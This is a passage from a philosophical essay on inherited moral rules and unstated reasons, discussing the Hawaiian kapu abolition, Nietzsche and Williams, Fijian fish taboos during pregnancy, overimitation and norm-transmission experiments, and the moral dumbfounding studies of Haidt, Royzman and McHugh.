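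Another problem is that MacIntyre uses the events of 1819 as evidence of what people understood in the 1770s, although a great deal had happened in between. Hawaiians had seen foreigners ignore the taboos without coming to harm, and some had secretly broken them without punishment from the gods. They had also heard that people in the Society Islands had abolished a similar system without suffering for it.

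Scholars disagree about how much this mattered. The anthropologist Robert Redfield thought that contact with Europeans had unsettled Hawaiians and led them to plan a deliberate reform. Alfred Kroeber thought they had grown tired of a system that had become too elaborate, and called this "cultural fatigue". Kroeber's explanation is closer to MacIntyre's, but people can tire of a rule and still know what it is for.

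If Redfield is right, the taboos may have fallen because people did understand the reasons for them. Suppose a woman eats apart from men because she believes that the gods will punish her otherwise. She sees one person after another break the rule unpunished, and she stops keeping it. Like the rat that stops pressing the lever once the pellets have made it ill, she was acting for an outcome and not out of habit. In Kalākaua's version of the feast, Liholiho says that they will test the gods by inviting all their anger. Kalākaua wrote in 1888 and may have invented the speech, but he evidently thought of the abolition as an experiment.

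The taboos may therefore have been easy to abolish because hardly anyone knew the reasons for them, or because many people knew the reasons and had stopped believing them. Knowing who gave up the taboos most willingly would help decide between these explanations. If people in the ports, who had seen foreigners break the taboos for years, gave them up more readily than people in remote valleys, that would suggest they were responding to reasons. If MacIntyre is right, what people had seen should have made little difference.

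### Nietzsche on inherited feelings

MacIntyre calls Friedrich Nietzsche the Kamehameha II of the European tradition for seeing that people who appealed to objective morality were really expressing their own will. MacIntyre expects a rule to lose its authority when people forget what it was for, but in section 40 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche describes rules that became more sacred because people had forgotten their purpose. People speculated endlessly about what a baffling custom might mean, and its most absurd part became the holiest. If this is right, forgetting the reason for a rule can protect the rule, since nobody can show that the reason has failed.

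In section 9, Nietzsche explains how that could happen. He claims that morality was originally nothing more than obedience to custom, and that people obeyed tradition because it commanded them, whether or not it was useful. Someone who followed a custom for any other reason counted as immoral, even if people had first adopted the custom for that reason. Anna may follow her family's rule for the same reason as its founders, but she would drop the rule if the reason failed, and her neighbours in such a community would see that as disloyal. Nietzsche adds that people feared supernatural punishment of the whole community for one person's offence. ʻĪʻī seems to have felt this fear, since he was afraid that god would be angry with all of them because the king had broken the taboo.

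In section 34, Nietzsche describes how moral feelings pass from one generation to the next. Children see what adults like and dislike, and copy it "as born apes", much as Mill said that a person who follows custom needs only an ape-like faculty. When they grow up, they find themselves with strong feelings and think it proper to justify them. The reasons they give have nothing to do with where the feelings came from or how strong they are. In section 35 he adds that behind each feeling is a judgement that somebody once made, often a false one. A person who trusts her feelings is therefore obeying her grandparents and their grandparents when she could be using her own reason and experience.

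This is an empirical claim, so evidence could support it. We would need independent evidence of what the grandparents believed, perhaps from letters or sermons. Their descendants would have to sincerely reject that belief and still have the feeling. The feeling should also survive when they lose an argument about it, since Nietzsche thinks their arguments don't produce it.

We would also have to rule out unfamiliarity. Suppose that Carol's grandmother avoided meat because she thought it polluted the soul, and that another woman's grandmother avoided it because she couldn't afford it. Both granddaughters grew up without meat, and neither believes that meat pollutes the soul. If meat seems equally odd to both, the grandmother's belief doesn't explain Carol's reaction. If Carol recoils from it and the other woman is merely curious, Nietzsche has some support. Even then, we would have to check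 that Carol doesn't still half believe what her grandmother believed. People can hold a judgement without stating it, as Beth does with her reason for avoiding leather.

ʻĪʻī's tears are not evidence for Nietzsche, because ʻĪʻī still believed the god would be angry. Hawaiians who no longer believed in the old gods but still shrank from eating with the other sex would be better evidence. The little evidence there is suggests the opposite. Frederick Bennett, who visited in 1834 and 1835, reported that young Hawaiians looked at a ruined temple much as the British looked at the remains of the druids. If he was right, the feeling had disappeared along with the belief in less than a generation. But Bennett was a passing visitor, and by then missionaries had spent about fifteen years teaching a different religion.

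### Williams on what reflection can destroy

Nietzsche wants people to rely on reason instead of inherited feelings. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), worries about what they may lose by doing so. He starts from what he calls thick ethical concepts, such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Someone who calls a man a coward describes him, and the facts may prove her wrong. She also gives people a reason to act, for example by not relying on him. An outsider can learn to use such a concept without sharing the values behind it, but he has to understand why it matters to the people who hold them.

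Williams then imagines a "hypertraditional" society, in which everyone uses the same thick concepts and nobody asks whether they are good ones to use. He asks whether its members have ethical knowledge. To know something, a person must have a true belief, and it must be no accident that the belief is true. If you look at a die and see a six, you know that it came up six, because you would have believed it was a four if it had come up four. People in the hypertraditional society can meet the last condition. If they call a boy a coward for running from a fire, and then learn that he ran to fetch water, they stop calling him one.

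One objection is that an outsider who rejects their concept can't call their judgements true, because then he would have to make them himself. Williams replies with an example from school slang. Pupils call a school building "Weeds", and by convention only pupils may use the name. A visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that a pupil who says so is telling the truth.

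Williams thinks that when members of this society begin to ask whether they should judge people in these terms at all, their reflection usually unsettles or replaces the old concepts without supplying a comparable body of ethical knowledge. People then lose knowledge they once had, so he concludes that "reflection can destroy knowledge". This idea would have shocked Socrates, though Michael Oakeshott similarly distrusted too much reflection in morals.

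*Williams on ethics, knowledge, and reflection* (2003) partly defends this conclusion by comparing ethical judgements with judgements about time. On Tuesday you can know that today is Tuesday. On Wednesday you can no longer make that judgement, although you haven't found any mistake in it. Similarly, reflection may prevent people from returning to an ethical point of view even if it hasn't shown that view to be wrong.

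The obvious reply is that reflection often destroys only the appearance of knowledge. If Hawaiians thought the gods would punish them for eating together, but the gods would have done nothing, they never knew they would be punished. Williams accepts this point in the case of magic. A claim that a spell made somebody ill is about causes, so an outsider can judge it false even if the person who made it followed all the local rules for such claims.

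The reply doesn't cover everything a Hawaiian might have claimed to know. On Kamakau's account, calling a pig *kapu* could mean that it was set aside for a god. That could be true even if the god did not exist, just as an atheist can agree that a church is consecrated. But Hawaiians also treated it as right to kill a woman who ate the pig. Williams would say that people in a hypertraditional society may simply live that way, without making any general claim about what is right. This is hard to accept when the practice includes executions, since people who kill someone for breaking a rule seem committed to thinking that she deserved it. If she didn't deserve it, they were mistaken, and reflection corrected their mistake.

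Williams's worry is more convincing in Beth's case. She sees that she ought not to buy the leather boots, but she can't say why. Suppose a clever friend keeps asking her why until she is embarrassed and buys them. She has lost something she knew if she was right about the boots and gave in only because she couldn't find the words, but she has lost a false belief if the friend has shown her that leather harms no animal.

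## Copying without knowing why: Fijian food taboos and laboratory traditions

A rule can protect people who don't know what it protects them from, so talking them out of it can harm them. Some Fijian food taboos may work this way. On the island of Yasawa, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid several kinds of fish that can carry a poison. When interviewers asked what would happen if they ate these fish, some women talked about the baby's skin and others said nothing would happen.

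### Fish that mothers avoid

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) reports on these taboos in three Yasawan villages. The main danger is ciguatera, a kind of fish poisoning. Microscopic organisms on seaweed make the toxins, which build up along the food chain and are most concentrated in large predatory fish. Victims suffer diarrhoea, tingling and other symptoms, sometimes for months, and a few die. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults in the villages, 58 per cent had had fish poisoning at least once.

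The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. More than 87 per cent said that the five most likely to be toxic (moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle) were taboo during pregnancy. Most women also named red snapper, another dangerous fish, unprompted. They could eat most other fish. During breastfeeding, many women dropped the taboos on shark and turtle, which are less toxic than the others.

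Seventy-five women then recalled their 269 pregnancies and any fish poisoning they had had. Their chance of poisoning was 7 per cent a year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich summarise this as a fall of 30 per cent in pregnancy and 60 per cent in breastfeeding. The 30 per cent figure fits only the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, when the rate was 4.8 per cent. The fall over the whole pregnancy was nearer 39 per cent, but sickness puts many women off all fish in the early months.

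These figures don't prove that the taboos prevent poisoning. Almost every woman keeps them, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare them with, and pregnant women may eat differently for other reasons. But breastfeeding women need more food and say they crave fish, so without the taboos one would expect them to be poisoned more often than usual, not less often.

The taboo covers the right fish, even though nobody seems to have worked out which ones are dangerous. Henrich and Henrich explain this by how people choose whom to copy. A girl first copies her mother and grandmother, who are close by and want her to do well. Later she may see that another woman is healthier or more respected, and copy her where her customs differ from the family's. The girl can't tell which customs account for the woman's success, so she copies many of them. If avoiding moray eel makes mothers and babies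 even slightly healthier, the women whom others copy will avoid it slightly more often than average, and the custom will spread over generations without anyone knowing about the toxin.

The women's accounts of how they learned the taboos, reported in the supplement *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, fit this theory. Seventy-seven per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. In two of the villages, 23 per cent also mentioned "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of childbirth and medicinal plants. Only 4 per cent mentioned their own experience, and all of them had also learned from other people. In the third village, where about three-quarters of the adults work at a luxury hotel, nobody mentioned wise women. Henrich and Henrich suspect that business success now earns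 more respect there than traditional knowledge. If so, they expect that village's taboos to drift away from the dangerous species over the next few generations.

A simpler possibility is that an earlier generation warned pregnant women off certain fish because they were poisonous, and their descendants forgot the reason, much as MacIntyre supposed of the Polynesians. Fish poisoning is common and unpleasant enough for people to notice which fish cause it. Elsewhere in Fiji, local informants name moray eel and red snapper among the poisonous ones, according to *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*. The interviews can't rule this possibility out because they cover how women learn the taboos now, not how the taboos began.

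### What the women know

The women agreed about which fish to avoid but not about why. Most expected harm to the baby, such as rough skin if the mother ate shark or smelly joints if she ate moray eel. Many said they didn't know, because they had never met anyone who had broken the taboo. Sixty-eight per cent could describe a case in which breaking a taboo had harmed a child, but these were often the same few incidents. Henrich and Henrich recorded no cases for most of the forbidden species, so a woman who went only by known cases would have eaten rock cod, shark and red snapper.

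She wouldn't have learned much more from her own experience. On average, the women had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Even if the taboos account for the whole fall in poisoning, a rough calculation suggests that they prevent about one episode for every four women over that time.

A Yasawan woman who can't say what harm moray eel does may still be doing more than imitating her mother. If she avoids it for her baby's sake, she shares the purpose of the women who taught her and lacks only the details. A pregnant woman in Europe who gives up soft cheese on her midwife's advice without having heard of listeria is in the same position. The women on Yasawa said that neighbours would be angry with a mother who broke a taboo and scold her, and more than half the time they added that someone would explain that she could hurt the baby. The villagers don't think that breaking these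 particular taboos angers the gods. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that people in eastern Indonesia, by contrast, say a woman who eats forbidden fish is "disobeying her mother". That reason is closer to Gandhi's vow, because it is about the person who passed on the rule.

People who don't know the details behind a rule can misapply it to new cases. Some Yasawan women also avoid freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich think these women heard conflicting advice about freshwater eels and extended the rule from moray eels, which villagers see as similar. In support, they found that women who avoided freshwater eels also agreed less with the majority about other foods (87 per cent agreement, against 93 for the rest), as one would expect if their instruction had been less clear in general. Beth also extended her rule, from beef to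 leather, but both come from a dead cow, which is the reason for the rule. Freshwater eels share only their shape with moray eels. So when someone applies an inherited rule to a new case, it matters whether she is following the reason for the rule or a resemblance between the cases.

### Copying useless steps

Henrich and Henrich's theory requires learners who copy more than they understand, and human children do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared young chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children. They watched a person push a stick into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then use it to take a reward out through an opening in the front. The first step achieved nothing, because a barrier inside the box kept the stick away from the reward. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied both steps. When the box was transparent and the barrier visible, the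 chimpanzees mostly skipped the first step, but the children still copied it.

Psychologists call this overimitation. Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie found in 2018 that bonobos didn't copy useless actions either, although children did. Bushman children in southern Africa overimitated much as Australian city children did in a 2010 study by Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that children of the Aka, who forage in the Congo Basin, overimitated far less, so upbringing may affect how much children copy.

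Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil argued in 2007 that when children see an adult deliberately do something, they come to believe that it helps to produce the result. The children in their experiments kept copying useless steps even after learning to spot them and being told to leave them out. Ben Kenward and his colleagues doubted this explanation, and most of the five-year-olds they interviewed in 2011 did not describe the useless step as necessary. In a later study by Kenward, many preschool children protested when a puppet left out the useless step, and some said what the puppet ought to have done. Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy found in 2013 that such protests were more common when the adult had presented the actions as a particular way of doing things, with its own made-up name, than as a means to a result.

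In 2019, Stefanie Hoehl and her colleagues reviewed roughly the first decade of this research and concluded that no single explanation covers all of it. Children may copy a useless step because they think it might have an effect, because they want to get on with the adult, or because they take it to be the proper way to do the task. In the last case they have a rule in Hart's sense, which they can acquire within minutes.

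It can be sensible to copy a step without knowing what it does. Native American cooks added ash, lime or lye to maize, which releases niacin, a vitamin that people who live mainly on maize otherwise lack. If a cook had left out the ash because it seemed to do nothing, the meal would have seemed normal, but her family might have become ill much later. A learner who skips every step she can't explain does better with a transparent box, where she can see what each step does, but worse with maize.

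### Traditions in the laboratory

Faithful copying preserves useless customs along with useful ones unless something removes the useless ones. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell created a useless custom in 1961 to see how long it would last. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged how far it moved without influence from others said about 4 inches. The researchers planted confederates who pretended to be ordinary participants and said 15 or 16 inches.

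MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, describe the version with the most confederates, three alongside one real participant. After each round a new participant replaced one confederate, so that by the fourth round only real participants remained. Then these left one by one as well. The estimates dropped sharply towards 4 inches over successive generations, because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people she had learned from. Jacobs and Campbell had thought that a tradition established this firmly might last undiminished.

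MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the custom had been too strange to last, partly because it allowed a range of only one inch. They repeated the experiment with schoolboys aged 16 to 19 and let the confederates' estimates vary more, from 9 to 15 inches in some groups and from 15 to 21 in others. Boys in groups without confederates averaged about 4 to 6 inches. The table gives the average estimate, and in brackets the share of the newest member's estimates that fell within the planted range.

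| Generation after the last confederate left | Planted range 9–15 inches | Planted range 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 (93%) | 15.9 (55%) |
| Fourth | 9.9 (70%) | 8.2 (5%) |
| Eighth | 7.3 (25%) | 6.5 (0%) |

A simple calculation reproduces the general pattern. Suppose a newcomer would estimate 4 inches on her own, the group says 16, and she reports the average, 10. The next newcomer hears 10 and says 7, and the one after that says 5.5. If each newcomer gives her own perception a weight of *w*, the *n*th newcomer's estimate is 4 + 12 × (1 − *w*)ⁿ inches.

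| Weight on own perception | Start | After 1 newcomer | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 16 | 10 | 7 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| One tenth | 16 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| None | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the last row, newcomers have no perception of their own to compare with what they hear, so the estimate never changes. The belief that moray eel gives a baby smelly joints is close to this case if pregnant women never eat moray eel, because then no one can see what happens when they do.

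The calculation is too simple because it assumes that all newcomers give their own perception the same weight. If they did, a group that started with higher estimates would always stay above one that started lower. But in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the groups with the more extreme custom had fallen below the others by the fourth generation. The boys probably trusted the group less when its estimates were further from what they saw. There were only two groups of each kind, so chance may also have contributed.

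Checking didn't bring anyone closer to the truth, either. The light never moved, so the right answer was zero, but the groups drifted from one wrong answer to another that came more naturally. A moral custom could decay in the same way. If a rule requires people to care about strangers, and each generation compromises between the rule and its own inclinations, the rule may weaken even if it is right.

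People learn more when they can measure results. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) discusses experiments in which people made paper aeroplanes in groups whose members changed one at a time. Later members built on earlier designs, and their aeroplanes tended to fly further.

Some customs last even though anyone can examine them. In 1971 Karl Weick and David Gilfillan taught groups of three an arbitrary method for a number game, then replaced the members one by one for 11 generations. Groups with a difficult method had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy method kept it to the end, since they had nothing to gain by switching to another that was just as easy. English spelling, by contrast, is awkward, as everyone can see, but it lasts because a person who spells sensibly on her own looks ignorant. Such pressure from other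 people may matter more generally. A model by Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, predicts that the reinforcement of norms sustains differences between cultures and that conformity does not.

### The five monkeys

A popular story describes an experiment much like Jacobs and Campbell's. Five monkeys live in a cage with bananas at the top of a ladder. Whenever one climbs, the experimenter sprays them all with cold water, and soon they attack any monkey that tries to climb. The experimenter then stops spraying and replaces the monkeys one at a time. Eventually none of the five monkeys in the cage has ever been sprayed, but they still attack any that climbs. Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad told a version in their business book *Competing for the Future* (1994), and speakers often use the story to mock pointless company rules.

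No known experiment matches the monkey story. The closest is one that G. R. Stephenson published in 1967. He used blasts of air to train rhesus monkeys to avoid an object, then put each one in a cage with the object and an untrained monkey. One trained male pulled his partner away from the object, and two others made threatening faces while cowering. Afterwards, the untrained males touched the object much less than usual, even when alone. This suggests that one monkey can pass on a fear to another that has never felt the punishment. But the experiment had no ladder or cold water, and because Stephenson worked with pairs, he didn't show that such a fear survives the replacement of a whole group.

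The story works only because the listener knows the hose is gone and the monkeys don't, a detail its tellers pass over. If the experimenter were still there with the hose, the same attacks would keep every newcomer dry, and the rule would look wise.

### The argument from survival

People sometimes argue that an inherited rule deserves trust because the many generations who lived by it would have dropped it or died out if it did harm. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* retells stories that support this view. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country usually starved, although there was plenty to eat around them. They were as intelligent as the local people but had not inherited the local customs.

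A rule's survival is stronger evidence that it is useful when useless rules rarely last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new rules are useful and that 80 per cent of the useful ones last. If people can check their rules and only 20 per cent of the useless ones last, then 80 per cent of the old rules are useful. If nobody can check and 70 per cent of the useless ones last, the figure is only 53 per cent, barely more than the original half. Age is therefore good evidence for a method of building boats, but poor evidence for a claim about the afterlife, which nobody can check.

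Believers in a taboo can also see confirmation where there is none. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, some women blamed children's ringworm on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches while pregnant. Nobody has established such a link, according to *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*. Religious taboos can discourage checking, since people who regard a taboo as God's command may think it blasphemous even to ask for the reason, according to *Food taboos*, a review of the origins and purposes of such taboos.

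A rule may also last because it benefits the people who enforce it. *Influence of food taboos on nutritional patterns in rural communities in Cameroon* (2020), based on interviews with 30 people, lists taboos that let some people monopolise a food as one type. Men who reserve the best meat for themselves benefit from teaching that it harms women, and the Hawaiian taboos on pork and bananas may have lasted partly in this way. Other rules may help a group without doing much for most of its members. A passage from Henrich, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019), explains that groups in the highlands of New Guinea that raise more pigs can make more alliances, attract more people and expand their territory. Their customs spread because these groups win, even though some of their own men die in the wars.

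The accuracy of the Fijian taboos is a better reason to trust them than their age. They pick out the toxic fish and leave most of the others alone, and biologists can confirm this without knowing how old the taboos are. Even before anyone had confirmed it, a Yasawan woman would have been sensible to obey her grandmother, because she couldn't see the danger herself, she had other fish to eat, and her grandmother wanted the baby to be healthy. She would have had more reason to ask questions if she had had less to eat, since the forbidden fish make up about 17 per cent of what the villages' spear fishermen catch.

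The argument from survival is weakest for rules about how to treat outsiders. A food taboo that harms babies hurts the families that keep it, so other people may stop copying them. But if eating meat is wrong, the harm falls on animals, which have no influence on which customs people copy. Meat-eating could therefore have lasted for thousands of years whether or not it is wrong. The long history of vegetarianism in Gujarat is likewise weak evidence that the Gandhis were right.

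## Condemning without being able to say why: the moral dumbfounding experiments

When Beth's friends ask why she doesn't eat meat, they let her change the subject. Psychologists have studied what happens when the questioner keeps asking. A person is morally dumbfounded if they still call an act wrong after running out of reasons. If dumbfounded people really have no reasons, Beth's silence suggests that she has none either.

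Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described the first experiment in *Moral dumbfounding*, a report from Lund University. They wrote stories meant to be offensive but harmless and interviewed about thirty University of Virginia students about them. In one, Julie and Mark, siblings on holiday in France, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

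The other story is about Jennifer, who works in a pathology laboratory and is a vegetarian because she thinks killing animals for food is wrong. The laboratory prepares bodies donated to science. One night she sees a body due for cremation, thinks it irrational to waste edible meat, and takes a piece home. The donor died of a heart attack, and Jennifer cooks the flesh thoroughly, so there is no risk of disease.

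Jennifer objects to killing, and nobody killed the donor, so she acts consistently when she eats the meat. A vegetarian who shares her objection but is appalled by what she does must also object to something besides killing, even if they cannot say what.

The interviewer asked each student whether the act was wrong, then played devil's advocate. Students who mentioned inbreeding had to admit that Julie and Mark had used two kinds of contraception, and those who predicted emotional harm had to admit that the siblings suffered none in the story. The interviewer mainly replied that nobody had been harmed and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. For comparison, the students also discussed Heinz, a man who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife.

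*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that the share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end, a change of about four people in this small group. The lecture slides *What is moral dumbfounding?* quote the report's count of students who said they couldn't explain their view. There were 23 for Julie and Mark, 11 for Jennifer and only 2 for Heinz. Thirteen said the same about a task involving their soul, which the researchers did not class as a moral question, so the difficulty isn't limited to morality.

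The experiment is famous, but it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that the report doesn't say how many students counted as dumbfounded. Some of the 68 per cent who still condemned the siblings at the end may have had a reason they thought was good, so we can't assume they were all dumbfounded.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

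Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, proposed that moral judgements usually begin with intuition. Psychologists had mostly assumed that people reach them by reasoning. On his account, someone who hears about Julie and Mark feels revulsion and judges at once that they did wrong. She then looks for reasons, mainly to persuade other people. Haidt thought the reasons one person gives can prompt a new intuition in another, but that people seldom reason their way to a judgement alone. Nietzsche had said something similar about inherited feelings.

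Haidt and Björklund later mentioned a second experiment, in which half the participants also had to do a task that took up some of their attention. According to the course page *Moral Dumbfounding*, the extra task made them dumbfounded more often but did not change their verdicts. We would expect this result if condemning is easy and finding a reason takes effort, but also if people had reasons and needed their full attention to put them into words.

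Suppose Haidt's account fits Anna, and she felt meat was wrong long before she learned anything about farms. Her reason came after the feeling, but it may still determine what she does now, and the test with cell-grown meat could show whether it does.

### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman and colleagues thought that many people condemn Julie and Mark because they don't believe the act was harmless. They compared these people to Cassie, who eats only dolphin-safe tuna. A colleague gives her a tin without the label and assures her that he has looked into it and no dolphins were at risk. It is unreasonable for her to refuse the tuna if dolphins are her only concern and she trusts him completely, but not if she suspects that he hasn't looked very hard.

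They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it quite believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but doubted that the two would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

Then the researchers interviewed another 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These students could choose reasons from a list or add their own. The interviewer told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. The average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. This resembled the original result, but when the interviewer asked the students whether they could believe that there would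 be no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students, and all of them agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

Some students even withdrew reasons that the interviewer hadn't challenged. One was that the siblings could have been hurt. The fact that they weren't doesn't refute this, just as arriving home safely doesn't excuse driving drunk. Ten students said that incest breaks a moral rule, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason for condemning it, although the interviewer had spoken only about harm.

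In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. To qualify, a student had to believe that the act did no harm and that breaking a moral norm for enjoyment is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had said that the act was not OK. When interviewed, one changed her verdict and another gave up her principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth saw that his views conflicted but did not change them. He was the only dumbfounded person in the study, just under 2 per cent of the sample.

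This figure is probably too low. The method excludes anyone who picks a suitable principle from a list, even if the principle had nothing to do with her verdict. Royzman and colleagues also accept that people may infer that an act is harmful because they already think it wrong. A student who makes this inference sincerely believes that Julie and Mark will suffer, but that belief isn't why she condemned them. *Moral Dumbfounding* adds that the original prediction was about a difference between harmless and harmful cases, which this study didn't test because it left out Heinz.

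It also left out the Jennifer story. One objection to Jennifer eating part of a donated body is that the donor agreed to research, not to being eaten. McHugh used a revised version in which people donate their bodies for the general use of the laboratory's researchers, who may dispose of severed pieces as they see fit. This weakens the objection, but a reader could still think that a human body deserves respect even when nobody is left to be hurt.

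### Other ways of measuring it

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues used interviews and a computer task. Participants judged four stories, read challenges to their judgements, and could then say that nothing was wrong, give a reason, or admit that they had none. In the final version of the computer task, the rate of admitting to having no reason was 20 per cent among students and 16 per cent among people recruited online. The rates rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted written answers such as "it's just wrong".

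Researchers disagree about whether to count such answers. McHugh thinks that "because it's wrong" doesn't answer the question. Royzman and colleagues found that students who answered this way were more likely to believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. In their interviews, six students began with such statements, and all six could say more when asked. "It's just wrong" only repeats the verdict, but "it's incest" can be a complete reason for someone who accepts a rule against incest.

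McHugh ran two further studies in response to this criticism. He found that people do not reliably state the principles that might explain their judgements, and that they apply those principles inconsistently across situations. The inconsistency is the stronger evidence for Haidt, because people who fail to mention harm may still have been relying on it. Someone who cites harm to condemn Julie and Mark but ignores the same risk elsewhere may not have based their judgement on harm.

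In 2023 McHugh and other colleagues reported dumbfounding outside the West, in samples of 165 people from China, 181 from India, and 264 mainly from North Africa and the Middle East. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, the story that produced it most often varied between groups. For Westerners it tends to be the story of Julie and Mark, and for the Chinese participants it was the story of Jennifer. In the other two samples it was a story about Paul, who pushes a very fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

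Paul's case is odd because anyone who condemns him has an obvious reason, which is that he killed a man. Participants who said they had no reason may have meant that they had no answer to the point about the five lives. Losing an argument is different from never having had a reason, but the task seems to record both the same way.

### Intuitions that have learned something

Railton (2014) answered Haidt in *The affective dog and its rational tale*. Researchers had described moral intuitions as fast, automatic responses. Railton draws instead on neuroscience that treats emotion as a flexible learning system, which means an intuition can respond to evidence even when the person can't explain it. For example, a nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong. She has seen hundreds of patients and later learned which of them got worse, so her unease may reflect a pattern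 of breathing or colour that she has never put into words.

Sauer gives reasoning a larger role. In *Moral judgments as educated intuitions*, he argues that conscious reasoning seldom produces a moral judgement directly, but that it helped to form the intuition that does and can still correct it. Beth's mother may have explained to her at six that cows don't want to die. At thirty, Beth has forgotten the conversation and just feels that she ought not to buy the boots. An interviewer would find no reasoning immediately before her judgement, because the reasoning that shaped it took place twenty-four years earlier.

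McHugh reached a related view from his own experiments. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) describes moral judgement as a learned skill of sorting things into categories. Most people can pick out the chairs in a furniture shop but would struggle to define "chair". A good interviewer could soon find a stool that was a counterexample to their definition, yet they would still sort chairs correctly.

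People can also learn mistaken intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, argues that even if intuitions come from a sophisticated learning system, philosophers who appeal to them still have to show that those intuitions are trustworthy. The nurse's training works because she finds out whether her patients recover or get worse. A boy whose friends laugh whenever he is kind also gets feedback, but he learns from it what his friends like, not whether he should be kind.

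### Telling a trained intuition from a leftover reaction

Most people know something about families, jealousy and secrets, so a student who expects Julie and Mark's relationship to suffer is drawing on relevant experience. Hardly anyone has seen what happens when people eat their dead, so if revulsion at what Jennifer ate has a good reason behind it, that reason probably came from other people, as the Fijian mothers' knowledge of fish did.

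Changing the facts is a better test, if people have time to take in the change. Telling someone that no harm occurred may not be enough. Royzman and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which people read invented evidence about whether risk-takers make better firefighters. After the researchers told them the evidence was worthless, they went on judging much as if it were true. An intuition that took years to form could take just as long to change, so the fact that it survives a short interview doesn't show that it is a mere leftover.

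Researchers could instead give different versions of the story to different people. In one version, Julie and Mark could grow up apart and never learn that they are related. Someone whose intuition is about damage to family life should mind this much less, since there is no family life to damage. If she minds it just as much, she may be reacting to the word "incest" or may think that sex between relatives is wrong in itself. To find out which, researchers would have to ask whether she accepts what that principle implies in cases that don't disgust her.

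Disgust can be recognised by how it spreads. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) published a vegetarian's account of how meat came to disgust her within a year of giving it up. At first, only seeing people prepare it bothered her, but later so did anything it had touched, and a piece of chicken in her salad was almost as bad as a cockroach. As with the lentil curry from the mutton pan, her reaction to things meat had touched doesn't depend on harm to animals, although her decision to give up meat may have.

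Such disgust need not come from upbringing, either. IFLScience's *Vegetarians feel as disgusted about eating meat as omnivores do about cannibalism* describes research by Elisa Becker and Natalia Lawrence, who found that vegetarians respond to roast chicken much as meat-eaters respond to the idea of eating faeces. Lawrence says the feeling may develop when people deliberately cut down on meat. Anna's disgust at a steak could then result from keeping her norm, and we could learn little from it about why she keeps it.

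### What a missing answer is worth

Failing to state a reason is good evidence that a person has none only if people who have a reason can usually state it. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, people with reasons often couldn't, or didn't, state them. By the researchers' count, all 21 students who condemned the siblings had a reason, yet 15 of them (71 per cent) said that they had no strong one. Suppose we start by assuming that a person is equally likely to have a reason or not. Even if everyone without a reason says so, hearing someone say so should raise the probability that she has none only from 50 to 58 per cent.

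A gentler interview could tell us more. If only one in ten people with a reason failed to state it, the same admission would raise the probability to 91 per cent. The questioner would need to be patient, avoid arguing, and ask why the person keeps the norm now. Many family vegetarians who gave a social reason had instead been asked how their diet began.

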